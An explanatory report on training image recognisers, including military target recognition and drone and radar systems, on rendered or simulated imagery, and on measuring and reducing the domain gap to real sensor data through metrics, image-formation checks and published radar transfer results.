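# Image recognisers trained on synthetic imagery: assessing and reducing the gap to real sensor data

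## Why recognisers are trained on rendered images, and what the domain gap is

An image recogniser is a trained computer model that labels what an image shows (classification) or also marks where each object is (detection). Carmakers build recognisers into automatic emergency braking, and rescue teams use them to search drone footage for missing people. Armed forces use them to pick out vehicles in video, thermal and radar images, a task the defence field calls automatic target recognition (ATR). Developers usually train recognisers on many thousands of labelled examples. Where real examples are hard to get, they use computer graphics, sensor simulation or generative models to make rendered images, also called synthetic imagery.

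A recogniser trained on rendered images can do very well on new renderings but poorly on field images, which come from the real sensor in the conditions of use. Researchers call this mismatch the domain gap.

### From pixels to a label

The standard image recogniser is a convolutional neural network (CNN). To a computer, a greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A CNN slides small grids of weights, called filters, across that grid. For example, a filter might be three pixels wide and three high, with −1 in each cell of its left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's nine weights by the nine pixel values underneath and adds up the products.

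Suppose a patch of image is six pixels wide and six high, and every row has the values 10, 10, 10, 10, 90, 90. The 10s are dark ground on the left, and the 90s are the pale side of a truck on the right. Where the filter covers only ground, the products cancel and the sum is 0. Where it straddles the boundary, the sum is 3 × (90 − 10) = 240. The filter fits into four positions across and four down, so the result is a four-by-four grid, called a "feature map". Every row of it contains 0, 0, 240, 240, and the high values mark the dark-to-pale edge.

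The network then sets any negative values to zero and applies pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block. This shrinks the map to two rows, both 0, 240. If the truck moves one pixel to the right, the rows of the feature map change to 0, 0, 0, 240, but the pooled rows are still 0, 240. Pooling therefore gives some tolerance to small movements but loses the exact position.

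A real network has dozens or hundreds of filters per layer. Each later layer runs its filters over the maps from the layer before, so combinations of edges come to represent wheels, windows or limbs. The last layer computes one weighted sum per class. Suppose the sums are 3 for "truck", 1 for "car" and 0 for "nothing". The usual final step (softmax) raises the constant *e* to the power of each sum and divides each result by their total, which gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. These look like probabilities, but nothing so far guarantees that classes scored at 0.84 are correct 84% of the time.

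During training, the computer repeatedly compares the recogniser's output with the correct label, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly. The weights end up encoding whatever separates the classes in the training images, which may have little to do with the objects themselves. If all the rendered trucks stand on the same asphalt texture, a filter that responds to asphalt lowers the training error as well as one that responds to wheels. Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues describe relying on such shortcuts as a known tendency of trained models in their 2024 overview of simulated training data, *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*. They add that the shortcuts typically do not work on data from other sources.

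Fog that cuts the contrast between truck and ground from 80 to 8 also cuts the single edge filter's response from 240 to 24. In long-wave infrared (LWIR), where brightness represents heat, a cold truck on sun-warmed ground reverses the edge, so the filter's sum becomes negative and the network sets it to zero. Another filter would probably respond to the reversed edge if the training images included cold trucks, but otherwise the network may not have one.

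A detector also predicts boxes. At many positions on the later feature maps, it outputs class scores and four numbers that give the edges of a rectangle. Some detectors, such as the widely used Faster R-CNN, first propose promising regions and then classify them, while others, such as FCOS, predict classes and boxes in one pass over feature maps of several scales. The detector then deletes boxes that largely overlap a higher-scoring one.

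Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a box is right. The usual rule divides the area shared by the reported and labelled boxes by the total area they cover. A ten-by-ten-pixel box that sits three pixels too far to one side shares 70 pixels out of 130, or 54%, and passes a 50% threshold. At four pixels off, the figure is 60 out of 140, or 43%, so the report counts as false and the object as missed. A detector must therefore both name and place an object correctly. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, give this as a reason why many robustness methods designed for classification are difficult to transfer to detectors.

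Many newer recognisers replace some or all of the convolutions with transformers, a different kind of network. They also learn their weights from the training images, so the domain gap affects them too.

### Labels without labellers

A person has to label a photograph after it is taken, but a renderer starts from a description of the scene and can produce the labels along with the image. The developer specifies three-dimensional models of the objects, their surface materials, the lights and the camera position. For each pixel, the renderer works out which surface is visible and how much light that surface sends to the camera. Because this step identifies the surface, the renderer can also output a second grid that holds the object's number at every pixel. The smallest rectangle around all the pixels numbered 17 is the box for object 17. The renderer can also output each object's distance,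 its pose and how much of it is hidden, with no extra work.

A renderer's labels match the scene file perfectly, but they may differ from the labels on field images. A renderer will draw a box around a truck even if only four pixels of it show behind a hedge, whereas a human annotator would probably skip it.

Recognisers are trained on rendered images partly because preparing real ones takes so much work. *Strength in swarms*, the British Army's account of a drone experiment, says a system needs thousands of images before it can reliably identify objects on a battlefield, and quotes a drone pilot who calls entering them "a mammoth task". Heslinga and colleagues add that secrecy restricts access to much military data, that historical and threat data are scarce, and that the objects change. After a repaint, an upgrade or new camouflage, a large and expensive collection of real images may no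 longer represent what the sensor will see. They also mention privacy, which matters most for images of people, since a rendered pedestrian does not show a real person's face.

Rendering also gives developers control over the scene. They can show the same vehicle from every angle, in rain and in sun, and can render a child stepping out from behind a parked van at night, which no responsible team would stage. This control is useful for testing as well as training. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe synthetic data as a "probe" because an experimenter can change one thing at a time, such as the fog, so that a drop in performance points to its cause. Field images rarely allow this, since the weather, the light and the place tend to change together.

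### Four ways to make the images

"Synthetic" covers several different processes, and anyone assessing a recogniser needs to ask which one the developer used, because each introduces errors at a different point.

Graphics engines come from the games industry and are designed to quickly produce pictures that look right to a person. Unreal Engine is a common choice, for infrared as well as daylight scenes. Nadell and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Heslinga and colleagues, used it to generate a large training set and then checked the result on real infrared data. But looking right to a person is a weak test for a heat image, since few people are trained to judge how warm a parked lorry should appear at dawn.

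Physics-based sensor simulation starts from the quantities that the sensor measures, which for LWIR include surface temperatures, the heat each material gives off, losses in the air and noise in the detector. For synthetic aperture radar (SAR), the simulation computes echoes. The "synthetic" in that name refers to the way the radar builds up a large antenna by moving, and ordinary SAR images are real sensor data. Heslinga and colleagues cite an early case in which Moate and colleagues (2018) trained a CNN only on infrared images rendered from computer-aided design models of vehicles. Even when a simulation's equations are correct, a wrong input, such as an incorrect engine temperature, produces a wrong image. Detailed simulations also tend to need specialists and long computing times.

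Compositing puts an object, rendered or cut out of another picture, into a real background. A considerable advantage is that the clutter (background that can cause false alarms) is real. But if the inserted object is a little sharper than its surroundings or lacks a proper shadow, the network can learn to detect the pasting. Compositing also works with sensors other than cameras. In one study, Heslinga and colleagues inserted simulated objects into measured sonar data.

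Generative models, which produce images from patterns learned on very large collections, are the newest source. Hofmeijer and colleagues follow an earlier review in distinguishing three uses of them: generating a complete image from a prompt, inpainting (adding an object to an existing scene), and translating one kind of image into another. They report one case in which a developer needed only a handful of real examples per vehicle class to generate useful extra training images. The developer doesn't need a three-dimensional model, which saves much work, but also has no scene file to supply exact labels automatically. The box has to come from the region that the developer asked the model to fill, from another recogniser, or from a person. Translation is also limited by what the original image records. Vo and colleagues (2024), also in the overview by Heslinga and colleagues, used a diffusion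 model, a type of generative model, to turn colour images into thermal ones. A colour photograph does not record whether an engine has been running, so the model has to fill in a plausible temperature.

These methods overlap. Inpainting, like compositing, puts new content into an existing image. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe work by Malizia and colleagues that uses a model handling both images and text to prompt the construction of scenes in the graphics program Blender from reference photographs. Exact labels are then available again, because a conventional renderer draws the final image.

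### The gap, defined

Let *x* stand for an image and *y* for its correct label. The training set is a sample from one probability distribution, $P_{\text{train}}(x, y)$, and the images met in use come from another, $P_{\text{field}}(x, y)$. Training looks for a recogniser *f* with a low average error under the training distribution. The user needs a low average error under the field distribution. The loss of performance is the difference between the two:

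$$\text{gap}(f) = E_{\text{field}}(f) - E_{\text{train}}(f)$$

Here $E_{\text{train}}$ should come from renderings that the developer kept out of training, or else the figure also picks up plain memorisation.

"Domain gap" refers both to the difference between the distributions of rendered and real images and to the loss of performance it causes, and the two need not be similar in size. A cartoonish rendering may reduce performance only slightly if the shapes are right, while a noise pattern that no human would notice may reduce it a great deal. Heslinga and colleagues attribute the difference to a lack of diversity, a poor fit to the domain and low fidelity. By fidelity they mean closeness to the measured data, so an abstract simulation with little detail can have high fidelity if it gets the relevant behaviour right.

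The distributions can differ in three ways, and it pays to keep them apart because they call for different remedies.

**The images look different.** The distribution of images $P(x)$ changes, but the correct label for any given image, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, a developer might train a pedestrian detector on crisp renderings, then use it in a car where rain on the camera lens blurs the pedestrians without changing their correct label. Better simulation of lenses and weather can help, and so can field images.

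**The classes occur in different proportions.** The share of each class, $P(y)$, differs between rendered and real images, while the appearance of each class, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. Suppose half the rendered images for a search-and-rescue system contain a person, but in a real search over open moorland perhaps one frame in several thousand does. Even if the rendered people were flawless, the recogniser would report people too readily, and most of its reports may be false. The developer can correct the scores using an estimate of the true proportions, but making the images more realistic would not help.

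The same image can have a different correct label in the field than in the rendered set, which means that $P(y \mid x)$ itself changes. For example, every six-wheeled truck with a canvas cover in a rendered set may be labelled "military truck", while in the field a timber haulier drives the same model, bought as army surplus. Images of the two trucks can be identical pixel for pixel. Neither a better renderer nor a larger network can fix this, because the image doesn't show who operates the truck. The remaining options are to add information from outside the image or to use a label that describes only what is visible, such as "six-wheeled truck with canvas cover".

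A rendered data set often has all of these faults at once, but real data can have them too. A recogniser trained on real photographs from one country in summer also has a domain gap when it is used in another country in winter. Hofmeijer and colleagues treat the step from synthetic to real data as a particularly challenging form of a general problem, which also arises when weather, surroundings or object appearance change. They add that even large foundation models, trained on very broad collections, perform worse on unfamiliar data, especially in niche fields.

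### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

One invented example can define the performance measures needed to quantify the gap. A detector processes 1,000 field images that contain 100 vehicles. It gives each box it draws around a possible vehicle a score between 0 and 1, and the system discards boxes that score below a threshold set by the user.

| Threshold | Vehicles found | Vehicles missed | False reports | Recall | Precision | False alarms per image |
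|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 50% | 96% | 0.002 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 70% | 88% | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 80% | 67% | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 10 | 210 | 90% | 30% | 0.210 |

Recall is the share of the vehicles present that the detector finds, which is 80 out of 100 at a threshold of 0.5. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, which is 80 out of 120 at the same threshold. The false alarm rate is the number of false reports per image, or per hour or square kilometre if that suits the task better. Simple accuracy is of little use for a detector because there is no natural way to count the places in an image where it correctly reported nothing.

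All four rows describe the same detector at different thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 finds ten more vehicles and adds 170 false reports, or seventeen for each extra vehicle found. A rescue team with someone to check each report might accept that, but it would be unacceptable for an emergency brake that acts on its own. The rate per image can also look misleadingly small. At one image per second, 0.21 false alarms per image is 756 an hour, compared with about seven an hour at the strictest setting.

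Average precision (AP) summarises the trade-off between precision and recall in one number by averaging precision over all levels of recall. A rough version using only the four rows above weights each precision by the recall gained in that row, which gives 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 0.75. The ten vehicles never found add nothing. Evaluation software does the same calculation using every distinct score as a threshold. AP50 is the AP when a box counts as correct at 50% overlap, and mAP is the mean AP over several classes.

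Published comparisons rely heavily on AP, which is reasonable for ranking methods but risky for judging a system, because AP depends only on the order of the scores. If haze lowers every score by the same proportion, the order and AP stay the same, but a detector kept at the threshold of 0.7 that worked on rendered images may report almost nothing. Anyone deciding whether to use a system therefore needs its recall and false alarms on field images, measured at the threshold it will use in operation.

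### Who uses them in 2026, and on what data

The US Army calls its version aided target recognition, which implies that the system assists a soldier. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025), an Army account, describes how soldiers at Fort Irwin in California tried it on small drones that searched an area and sent back detections on their own. The Army had not fielded the system at that point. According to a later report by the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, the Army's research centre has tested the technology with an operational unit and plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The centre trains the models on imagery of relevant objects from a range of environments. Neither account gives the number of images, the share that were rendered, or any figure for recall or false alarms. The praise from soldiers and programme staff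 is evidence of little more than that they liked the system.

Ukraine has gone furthest in making real data available. Its Avengers Labs platform lets developers train models on footage from the war, most of it from the country's DELTA combat system. In *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says the collection has 5 million annotated frames and that a private company would find it virtually impossible to build a data set of that scale and quality. On 24 August 2026 Britain and Ukraine signed an agreement on access, which the British government announced in *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. A defence source told Janes that Britain was considering using the data for decision support and target identification (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target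 identification*).

The official statement on access for companies, the UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*, followed on 25 September. It offers up to 12 British companies daylight and thermal drone imagery and video, with over 6 million detections of objects including tanks, artillery, infantry and Shahed drones. (This figure is not directly comparable with the Ukrainian one, which counts frames, because one frame can hold several detections.) In November, LB.ua's *Brave1 Dataroom обєднають з Avengers Labs для розвитку військових ШІ-моделей* (2026) reported that Ukraine was merging into Avengers Labs a second platform, on which more than 150 developers had worked on models for intercepting aerial threats. It named Denmark as a partner alongside Britain.

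Real images of some objects, seen from some drones, are no longer scarce, so the case for rendering them is weaker than it was a few years ago. However, according to LB.ua, partners can train and test models inside the protected environment and cannot take the data out. The footage also shows only one war, with its own landscape, sensors and vehicles. A coastguard with a thermal camera on a mast would still have to close most of the gap between its training images and its real sensor data.

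The Ukrainian ministry also says that a system trained on this collection detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, by day and by night. The ministry owns the system, and it gives neither a false alarm rate nor a description of the test behind this recall figure. In the invented table, 70% recall came with ten false reports in 1,000 images, but a system with the same recall could produce ten thousand on the same images.

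## Finding where rendered images differ from sensor images

A drop in recall or precision shows that a gap exists but not what causes it. Renderings and field images can differ in appearance, meaning that they show the same scene with different texture, noise, contrast or colour. They can also differ in content, meaning which poses, clothing, crowding, occlusion and backgrounds occur, and how often. Photorealism helps only with appearance. If every rendering shows one upright pedestrian on an empty pavement, a more realistic renderer will not add crowds to the set.

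### Appearance and content

Krump and Stütz (2023), in *Deep Learning Based Vehicle Detection on Real and Synthetic Aerial Images*, measured the effects of appearance and content separately. They flew a drone around parked vehicles at a test area of the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich and took 4,516 photographs at four locations. They then used the drone's recorded positions to render a duplicate of each photograph, with the same vehicle, viewpoint, season and cloud cover. The content of each pair is nearly the same, so if a detector does better on the duplicates than on the photographs, the cause is mostly appearance.

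Krump and Stütz trained a common detector, YOLOv3, on more than 93,000 other renderings, each with a single vehicle. Its AP was nearly perfect on new renderings, 76% on the Munich photographs and somewhat higher on the duplicates. On UAVDT, a public set of real drone images with many busy city roads, it was 12.5%. For all these figures, a box counted as correct at a lenient 30% overlap. The largest drop was therefore between two sets of real images, which they attribute to content. Differences in appearance may explain part of it, because the two sets come from different cameras.

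They then changed the training set one feature at a time. Putting several vehicles in each rendering raised AP on UAVDT by almost 22 percentage points but slightly lowered it on the Munich photographs, which show one vehicle each. Scattering other objects around the vehicle lowered AP on UAVDT and raised it on the Munich photographs. Using 466 vehicle models instead of 80 made little difference on either dataset. These results suggest that more variety is not always better and that the content of the renderings has to match the operating conditions.

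To check content, an assessor can take a few hundred field images and record the number of objects in each, their size in pixels, the viewing angle, how much of each object is hidden and what is behind it. The scene files contain the same information for the rendered images. If a third of the people in the field images are at least half hidden, but only one in fifty of the rendered people are, the assessor has found a content gap without training a model.

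### Object and scene

Checking the steps of image formation in order helps an assessor find differences in appearance, because an error at an early step affects everything after it. The first step is the object, which developers often represent with one clean three-dimensional model per class, without dents, mud, luggage or open doors. A rendered person may have the right proportions but wear a coat that never creases. The images then show unusually little variation within a class. An assessor can compare the model's dimensions with those in a manual, and its parts with photographs of several real examples.

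Radar is particularly sensitive to these errors. Two surfaces that meet at a right angle send a radar pulse straight back, so a small corner can produce a bright spot. The ground forms such a corner with any upright surface, so the height of a part above the ground matters too. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) compared vehicle models downloaded from the internet with the real vehicles in MSTAR, a public set of airborne radar images. The bulldozer model was 25 cm too wide and 30 cm too long, and its blade was raised, while the real blade rested on the ground. The rear spoilers on the model of a troop carrier were too high and produced corner echoes absent from the measurements. The researchers had also mistakenly given the properties of metal to a log strapped to the back of an anti-aircraft vehicle.

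Camus and colleagues left the errors in because a real user will rarely have an exact model of the vehicle that turns up. The makers of SAMPLE, a public set that pairs measured and simulated radar images, instead modelled the actual vehicles from notes and photographs and shifted each measured image to line up with its simulated partner. An ordinary network trained on simulated images scored 64% on SAMPLE. Camus and colleagues got 24% on MSTAR with their own simulations, and 43% when they randomly shifted the training images by up to five pixels, so imperfect centring was a large part of the problem. The two datasets' scores aren't directly comparable, since SAMPLE covers a narrower range of angles and partly different vehicles, but they do give an assessor good reason to ask how much the developer knew about the test vehicles when building the simulation. Two later radar studies, *Training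 Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) and *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), kept the harder setting, with downloaded models and generic materials.

The next thing to compare is the scene around the object. Rendered scenes tend to reuse a few pieces of terrain and to place objects in clear view. Their labels can also be odd. Ljungqvist, Nordander and colleagues (2023), in *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data*, used street scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and found labels for people inside vehicles, objects too distant to make out, and the bonnet of the player's own car. They removed the bonnet labels and every box smaller than 100 pixels in area. Looking through a few hundred random images with the boxes drawn on them will usually reveal problems like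 these.

### Light, heat and air

Renderers simplify how light bounces between surfaces and how air scatters it, so shadows may be too black, distant objects may be too clear, and an inserted object may be lit from a different side than its surroundings. A simple check is to divide the average brightness of each object by that of the ring of pixels around it, then compare the spread of these ratios in rendered and field images. Rain and darkness also change the physics of image formation and need separate tests.

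LWIR images show heat, so their patterns depend on the past few hours. An engine warms the bonnet above it unevenly, tyres heat up on the road, and a wall stays warm after sunset. A renderer that assigns one temperature to each part produces flat patches.

In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) compared real thermal images with synthetic ones, made by placing three-dimensional drone models in front of infrared-like backgrounds from a generative model. Within the drones, the variance of the brightness gradients was more than four times higher in the real images, which they attributed to uneven heating, sensor noise and optics. The synthetic backgrounds, however, were too detailed. They kept crisp foliage and terrain, whereas real thermal backgrounds fade towards an even grey as surfaces approach the same temperature. After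 the researchers added artificial noise, the typical texture of whole images was close to that of real ones, even though the drones were still too smooth. An assessor should therefore measure objects and backgrounds separately.

### Optics, electronics and processing

A virtual camera has a perfect lens unless someone adds flaws to it. *Active shooter detection and robust tracking utilizing supplemental synthetic data* (2023), a surveillance study, mentions "extremely well-defined edges" as a typical sign of game-engine images. Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, reduced the gap in urban object detection by adding lens and sensor effects to renderings. *Sensor Transfer* (2018) writes these effects as a chain applied to an image *I*, from the inside out:

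$$I_{\text{aug}} = f_{\text{color}}(f_{\text{noise}}(f_{\text{exposure}}(f_{\text{blur}}(f_{\text{chrom}}(I)))))$$

The innermost function shifts the colour channels slightly relative to each other, as a real lens does at the edges of objects. The next functions apply blur, exposure, sensor noise and colour balance, in that order. The order matters because blurring an image after adding noise would smooth the noise away.

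Each link in the chain can be measured. To measure blur, an assessor can photograph a straight boundary between black and white and count the pixels over which the brightness rises from 10% to 90% of the way from black to white. The rise may span one pixel in a rendering and three in an image from the real camera. To measure noise, the assessor can photograph an evenly lit wall repeatedly and calculate how much each pixel fluctuates at that brightness. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that renderings vary less than photographs in their fine detail, a difference that a training method called PASTA tries to correct.

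The camera then turns its measurements into a picture. It brightens dark areas, sharpens edges and adjusts colours, and these steps affect detection. In *Efficient Visual Computing with Camera RAW Snapshots* (2022), a detector using unprocessed sensor values did clearly worse than one using the camera's finished images. With a standard brightness correction, the detector using sensor values did better than the one using finished images.

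The equivalent step in a thermal camera can change the image greatly. The sensor records thousands of levels, typically 14 or 16 bits per pixel, but most detectors take 8-bit images with 256 levels. Automatic gain control chooses the range of measurements to spread over those levels, and tone mapping sets how they are spread. If the camera maps the range from the coldest to the hottest point linearly, then in a scene between 10 and 20 °C, a person whose coat is 5 degrees warmer than the ground stands out by about 128 grey levels. When a lorry with a 110 °C exhaust drives into view, the range grows to 100 degrees and the same person stands out by only 13 levels, a drop that a renderer with a fixed conversion does not reproduce.

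Stretching also leaves gaps between pixel levels. If a raw image has 60 distinct values and the camera spreads them over 256 levels, most levels stay empty and the histogram looks like a comb. Liiv and colleagues measured this roughness by adding up the differences between neighbouring bars. On average, the histograms of real images were rougher than those of synthetic images by 1.24 standard deviations, the largest difference they measured between the two sets. They also found substantial differences between real data sets, because each camera has its own hardware and gain control. Renderings therefore need to match images from the particular camera, not just thermal images in general.

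Camera manufacturers do not always publish how they process images. According to *Joint tone mapping and denoising of thermal infrared images via multi-scale Retinex* (2023), a widely used data set from the camera maker FLIR contains both 16-bit and 8-bit images, but the algorithm that converts the former to the latter is unknown. Some alternative algorithms made the same measurements look sharper but noisier. It is safest to record both raw and processed images from the actual camera and, if the manufacturer allows it, to run the renderings through the same processing.

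The last step is compression. Developers often store renderings without loss, while a drone may send heavily compressed video whose quality falls with distance. JPEG compresses an image in blocks of eight by eight pixels, so if brightness jumps in a sensor image are larger at every eighth column than elsewhere, the image has been JPEG-compressed. The training images should then be JPEG-compressed too.

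### Using a network to find the differences

Inspecting every property by hand is hard, and some flaws are invisible to people. An alternative is to train a small network to tell simulated images from measured ones. If it fails, the simulation is at least good enough that this particular network can't detect the difference.

Blanford and Williams (2024), in *Understanding Model Fidelity for Training Synthetic Aperture Sonar Image Classifiers*, tried this with sonar. The seabed is a major difficulty because its echo comes from countless small irregularities, which a simulation replaces with a limited number of points. Since a real seabed is hard to control, they worked in air with a loudspeaker and microphones, using plastic spheres as objects and a layer of plastic pellets as the rough seabed. They simulated the same scenes and trained 14 small CNNs to identify the source of each image.

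They scored each network by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it ranks a random image from one source above a random image from the other. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means guessing. From *p* = AUC they defined the apparent fidelity of the simulation:

$$\alpha = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At an AUC of 0.5, α is 1, and the simulation is indistinguishable from a measurement. At 0.9 it is 0.47, and at 0.99 only 0.08. When the images showed nothing but background, most values of α were below 0.1, so the networks separated the sources almost perfectly. The spheres alone were also easy to tell apart. Blanford and Williams suspect that their equations, which assume perfectly rigid spheres, missed some vibration and surface roughness, and that they modelled the loudspeaker too simply. (They are inconsistent on whether more points helped the simulated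 background. They describe α as falling with more points but call this rising fidelity, which contradicts their definition.)

Fidelity appeared higher when they combined a simulated sphere with a measured background, or a simulated background with measured spheres. They conclude that cruder simulations may be good enough for complex scenes. That is plausible but unproven, because the physical errors were still there and their networks had at most about 11,000 adjustable values. A larger network might detect the errors. The scenes also left out shadows and seabed ripples. As they point out, simulated images may still be useful for training even if a network can tell them apart from real ones.

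The method's main limitation is that it shows whether images differ, but not whether the difference matters. Krump and Stütz dealt with this by using the same data to answer two questions. They measured properties of each image such as colour, noise, blur, edges and contrast. They then trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, to tell photographs from their rendered duplicates. It did so almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.996. Of 16 methods for ranking the properties, 11 picked out noise, more than picked out any other property. Measures of colour came next.

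A further tree predicted whether the detector trained on renderings would be right or wrong on the Munich photographs. It reached 0.968, but the ranking was different. The dominant colour inside the box came first, chosen by 13 methods, followed by the place where the drone took the picture. Noise and blur had little or no influence, so the most obvious difference between the two kinds of image had little to do with the errors. A developer who had looked only at the first ranking would probably have concentrated on the noise model.

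The training renderings already contained random noise, so the detector may have learned to cope with noise that might hinder one trained on clean renderings. Colour and place are also hard to separate, because there were only four locations, each with its own ground. Krump and Stütz could not tell whether the colour of the vehicle or of the background was responsible. The method would still suit another system if the developer has enough labelled field images to know where the detector fails.

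### When a flaw becomes a shortcut

A rendering flaw does the most damage when it predicts the label. Suppose a developer pastes rendered people into photographs of hillsides, and the people are always brighter than the ground because the virtual lamp is too strong. If the hillside patches without people in the training set are never brighter than their surroundings, brightness alone predicts whether a patch contains a person.

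A very simple recogniser might use two cues to detect people in image patches. The shape cue *s* is +1 if the outline looks like a person and −1 if it doesn't. The lighting cue *l* is +1 if the patch is brighter than its surroundings and −1 otherwise. The recogniser reports a person if *as* + *bl* is above zero, and training sets the weights *a* and *b*. Some people are crouching or half hidden, so the shape cue is right in only 90% of the training patches, but the lighting cue is right in all of them. Lighting is right whenever the two disagree, so training increases *b* until it is larger than *a*, for example *a* = 1 and *b* = 3.

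This recogniser makes no errors on new renderings, because they share the flaw. On a real hillside, a person standing in shade scores 1 − 3 = −2, and the recogniser misses them, however clear the outline is. A sunlit boulder scores −1 + 3 = 2 and triggers a report. The lighting cue determines the result in every case, so recall equals the share of people who happen to be brighter than the ground. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Neither more renderings from the same process nor a more detailed model of the person would help.

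A developer can expose a shortcut by breaking the link between the flaw and the label. They can darken the pasted people and check whether recall drops sharply, or paste boulders into the hillside under the same lamp and check whether the recogniser reports them. They can also blank out the object. If the recogniser still gives the right answer, it is using something other than the object. Camus and colleagues warn that this can happen with real data too, since MSTAR's usual training and test images show the same vehicles in the same places, and a network can use the ground around them.

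Reasonable rendering choices can give a network misleading shortcuts. Liiv and colleagues made their rendered drones glow more strongly against dark backgrounds to keep enough contrast. A network trained on these images could learn that drones always stand out, but a real drone may be nearly as cold as the sky behind it.

A flaw shared by every image in a purely rendered set, such as missing noise, can't become a shortcut, because it appears with every label. It may still hurt performance. Carelessly adding real images can create a shortcut, however. If all the images with vehicles are rendered and all the empty ones are real photographs, the absence of noise perfectly predicts "vehicle". An assessor should therefore ask for a table of the number of rendered and real images for each label.

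### Texture, shape and the later layers

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether CNNs rely more on shape or texture, using images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a boat covered in the texture of a chair. CNNs mostly classified the images by texture, whereas people mostly went by shape. Many researchers concluded that CNNs are biased towards texture, which would make unrealistic surfaces the most serious flaw in a rendering.

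Later work has weakened that conclusion. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the "texture" in these pictures included pieces of outline and covered the background as well as the object. The people in the experiment also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard CNN kept 80% of its original accuracy without fine texture, and 83% when they cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys the overall shape. With a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up parts such as wheels and ears, the CNN kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Newer training methods raised the CNN's 28% to 62%.

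The standard CNN therefore relied mainly on local shape features. In a rendering, this means the edges and fittings of the 3D model matter at least as much as its surface. Aerial imagery may be an exception, because Burgert and colleagues found that networks for remote sensing rely more on texture than those for ordinary photographs. However, they tested classification, and a detector may behave differently.

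A related question is where in the network the training data leaves its mark. Ljungqvist and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on real driving images from the Berkeley Deep Drive set and separately on the game images. On real images, the real-trained detector reached an mAP of 0.43 and the game-trained one 0.12. On game images, the scores were 0.44 and 0.89. They then fed 200 real images to both detectors and compared the outputs layer by layer with a measure called centred kernel alignment:

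$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

*X* and *Y* hold the outputs of the same layer in the two detectors, with one row per image and each column shifted to an average of zero. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is near 1 if images with similar outputs in one detector also have similar outputs in the other, and near 0 if the patterns of similarity are unrelated.

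The first 13 layers all scored above 0.9, while the three layers that output the boxes and classes scored between 0.05 and 0.2. Both detectors started from the same weights, already trained on real photographs, and their early layers may have kept them, so the high scores don't show that early layers are unharmed by rendered data. Ljungqvist and colleagues also trained a version in which the game images could change only the later layers, and it also scored 0.12 on real images. The damage in this version must therefore have arisen in how the later layers learned to combine ordinary features.

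That is equally consistent with shortcut learning and with a difference in content, since the game's fictional city has its own mix of streets, vehicles and people. Ljungqvist and colleagues compared only one real data set with one synthetic one, and had to shrink the images to 32 by 32 pixels for the layer comparison. They suggest comparing several real and several synthetic sets as groups, which would help to separate the effect of rendering from the effect of changing data sets.

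## What published tests show about transfer from rendered to real images

Published accuracy for recognisers trained only on simulated radar images ranges from about 20% to almost 95%, even when the real test images come from the same measurement campaign. A developer can therefore quote a true figure that is barely relevant to the system they are offering. To judge such a claim, an assessor needs to know how closely the simulations matched the test conditions, whether real images were used at any stage of development, and what task the recogniser was given.

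### Radar simulations that copy the test vehicles

The real images in this comparison come from the MSTAR campaign. The standard MSTAR benchmark shows ten classes of vehicle from all sides, with 3,671 real images for training and 3,203 for testing. SAMPLE, which pairs real images with carefully matched simulations, also has ten classes, but only 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing, all from a 70-degree sector. Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy on either.

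Camus and colleagues summarise and re-test the best-known result on SAMPLE, from *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* by Inkawhich and colleagues (2021). Inkawhich and colleagues started from ResNet18, the common CNN that scored 64%. They added random noise to the training images, switched off random parts of the network during training (dropout), and softened the labels so that the correct class counted as very likely instead of certain. Together, these changes raised accuracy to 91%. Averaging the outputs of several networks trained in similar ways raised it to almost 95%.

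Camus and colleagues applied the same methods to simulations from MOCEM, a radar simulator that the company Scalian DS develops for the French defence ministry. These are the simulations with the raised bulldozer blade and the metal log. The recipe that had greatly improved accuracy on SAMPLE, to 91%, scored 20% on MSTAR, or 31% when the training images were randomly shifted. In both cases the ordinary network scored higher without the recipe. All the networks converged normally, so the problem could not be seen during training.

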